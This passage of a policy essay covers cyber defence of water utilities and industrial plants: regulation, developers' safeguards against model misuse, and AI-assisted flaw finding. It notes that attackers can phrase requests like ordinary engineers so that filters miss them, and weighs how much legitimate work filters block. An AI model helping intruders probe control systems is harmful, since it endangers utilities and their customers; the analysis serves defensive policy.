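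In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky propose a federal plan with stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. That division makes sense because a three-person utility could not comply with rules written for a big city, and its customers would pay any fine through their water bills. But purely voluntary help misses utilities that don't respond to offers. A short list of requirements for every utility, such as keeping controllers off the public internet and replacing factory passwords, would cost little if it came with a technician's help. States can also use existing operator licensing rules. New York, for example, gives wastewater operators four hours of training credit for the Cyber Readiness Institute's course.

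The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators to handle vulnerabilities, manage risks from their suppliers and send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Managers are answerable for compliance, and the most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

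NIS2 mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover, although it also covers some smaller operators whose failure would be serious. It would not normally cover a scheme the size of the one in County Mayo, which has about 180 homes. Europe therefore has a general duty that the American water sector lacks, but the smallest operators are largely left out in both places.

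### What AI developers can hold back

Attackers do not need approval from a regulator or a water board, but those who use a commercial model depend on the company that runs it. To limit misuse, developers mainly restrict who gets the strongest models, block requests that look like attacks, ban accounts, and publish what they find.

Anthropic has gone furthest on restricted release. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the model stayed restricted because the company had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for general release,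 and knew of no other developer that had. By August the company was widening access again. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that it was adding the successor model to its security product and starting a $35 million fund for open-source software.

The argument for a head start is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. A few months are enough to fix much ordinary software, but they are a short time for a plant. Because open-weight models are only months behind, a power station that shuts down every May may have to rely on its firewall instead of a fix. The head start is also shrinking among the most advanced models, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with its own safeguards.

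Misuse is hard to block in industrial work. An engineer who has taken over an old pumping station may ask a model to explain the PLC's program, write a script that reads the tank level, or work out why a set point keeps changing. An intruder may ask for the same things in the same words. The GPT models that sorted the stolen data in Monterrey may have received only ordinary-looking requests of this kind.

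Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI company receives 100,000 requests about industrial controllers and 100 come from attackers. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the rest would block 90 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Many of the blocked engineers would work at small utilities with no specialist to ask, so a stricter filter could make the people it is meant to protect less secure.

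Developers can make limits on models less of an obstacle to defenders by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved organisations wider access for particular defensive tasks. A security firm will go through the approval process, but a utility with only one employee probably won't. Developers could give these utilities access through water associations or equipment makers, which already know their members and customers.

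There are no public figures on how many attacks such filters prevent, and neither AISI's nor Frenos's tests measured this. Anthropic said after Monterrey that its newer model included tools to disrupt such misuse, but that claim needs to be tested by people with industrial knowledge making realistic requests, both honest and hostile.

Bans and public reports come after an attack has begun, and neither works on open-weight models. Anthropic's bans in the Monterrey case became public about two months after the campaign began. A ban delays an attacker, and the records behind it can help investigators. A public report can include evidence that no victim has, but the companies choose what to publish and have an interest in appearing both vigilant and technically impressive.

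All four measures therefore mostly affect attackers who have modest skills and rely on commercial services. AI is supposed to help these attackers most, so the measures are worth having, but they will become less effective as more such attackers move to open models.

### AI on the defenders' side

Owners can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. By June 2026 Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its partners' software. Sabin reports that Anthropic itself concluded that AI finds flaws quickly but people still struggle to check and fix them.

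One response is to automate more of the process. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, regularly examines open-source projects that sign up and sends the maintainers an explanation of each flaw, proof that it is real and a suggested repair. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that some projects had asked for everything the model found, even findings nobody had reviewed. The reports go out without a human check and can be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000. Early reports are valuable to maintainers who have time to sort them, but they add to the backlog of those who don't.

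Industrial products often contain open-source components, so these scans could help plants. But AI does little to shorten the wait for the manufacturer's update or for the plant's next shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged such limits when it announced its October programme, calling critical infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

Equipment makers are better placed than owners to use the results. Rockwell can have a model search the software of an unsold controller for faults and correct them before any units leave the factory, but this does not fix the PLCs already in use.

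Owners can get more from AI by giving it work that does not require a shutdown. A model could draw up an inventory from purchase records and saved network traffic, identify unused firewall rules, or explain a controller program whose author has retired. Booz Allen's agents found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems in a laboratory, and an owner could use the same skill to map a plant. Letting a model read copies of files and traffic would be safer than letting it query live equipment.

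The owner still needs somebody who can check the model's answers. ZionSiphon's makers seem to have trusted a model's guesses about desalination plants, and an operator who trusts a model's guess about a chlorine set point could do serious harm. A visiting technician who knows pumps and uses a model to help read the program could cover many more small utilities than a security specialist working alone, but most of those utilities would still have trouble paying for the visit.
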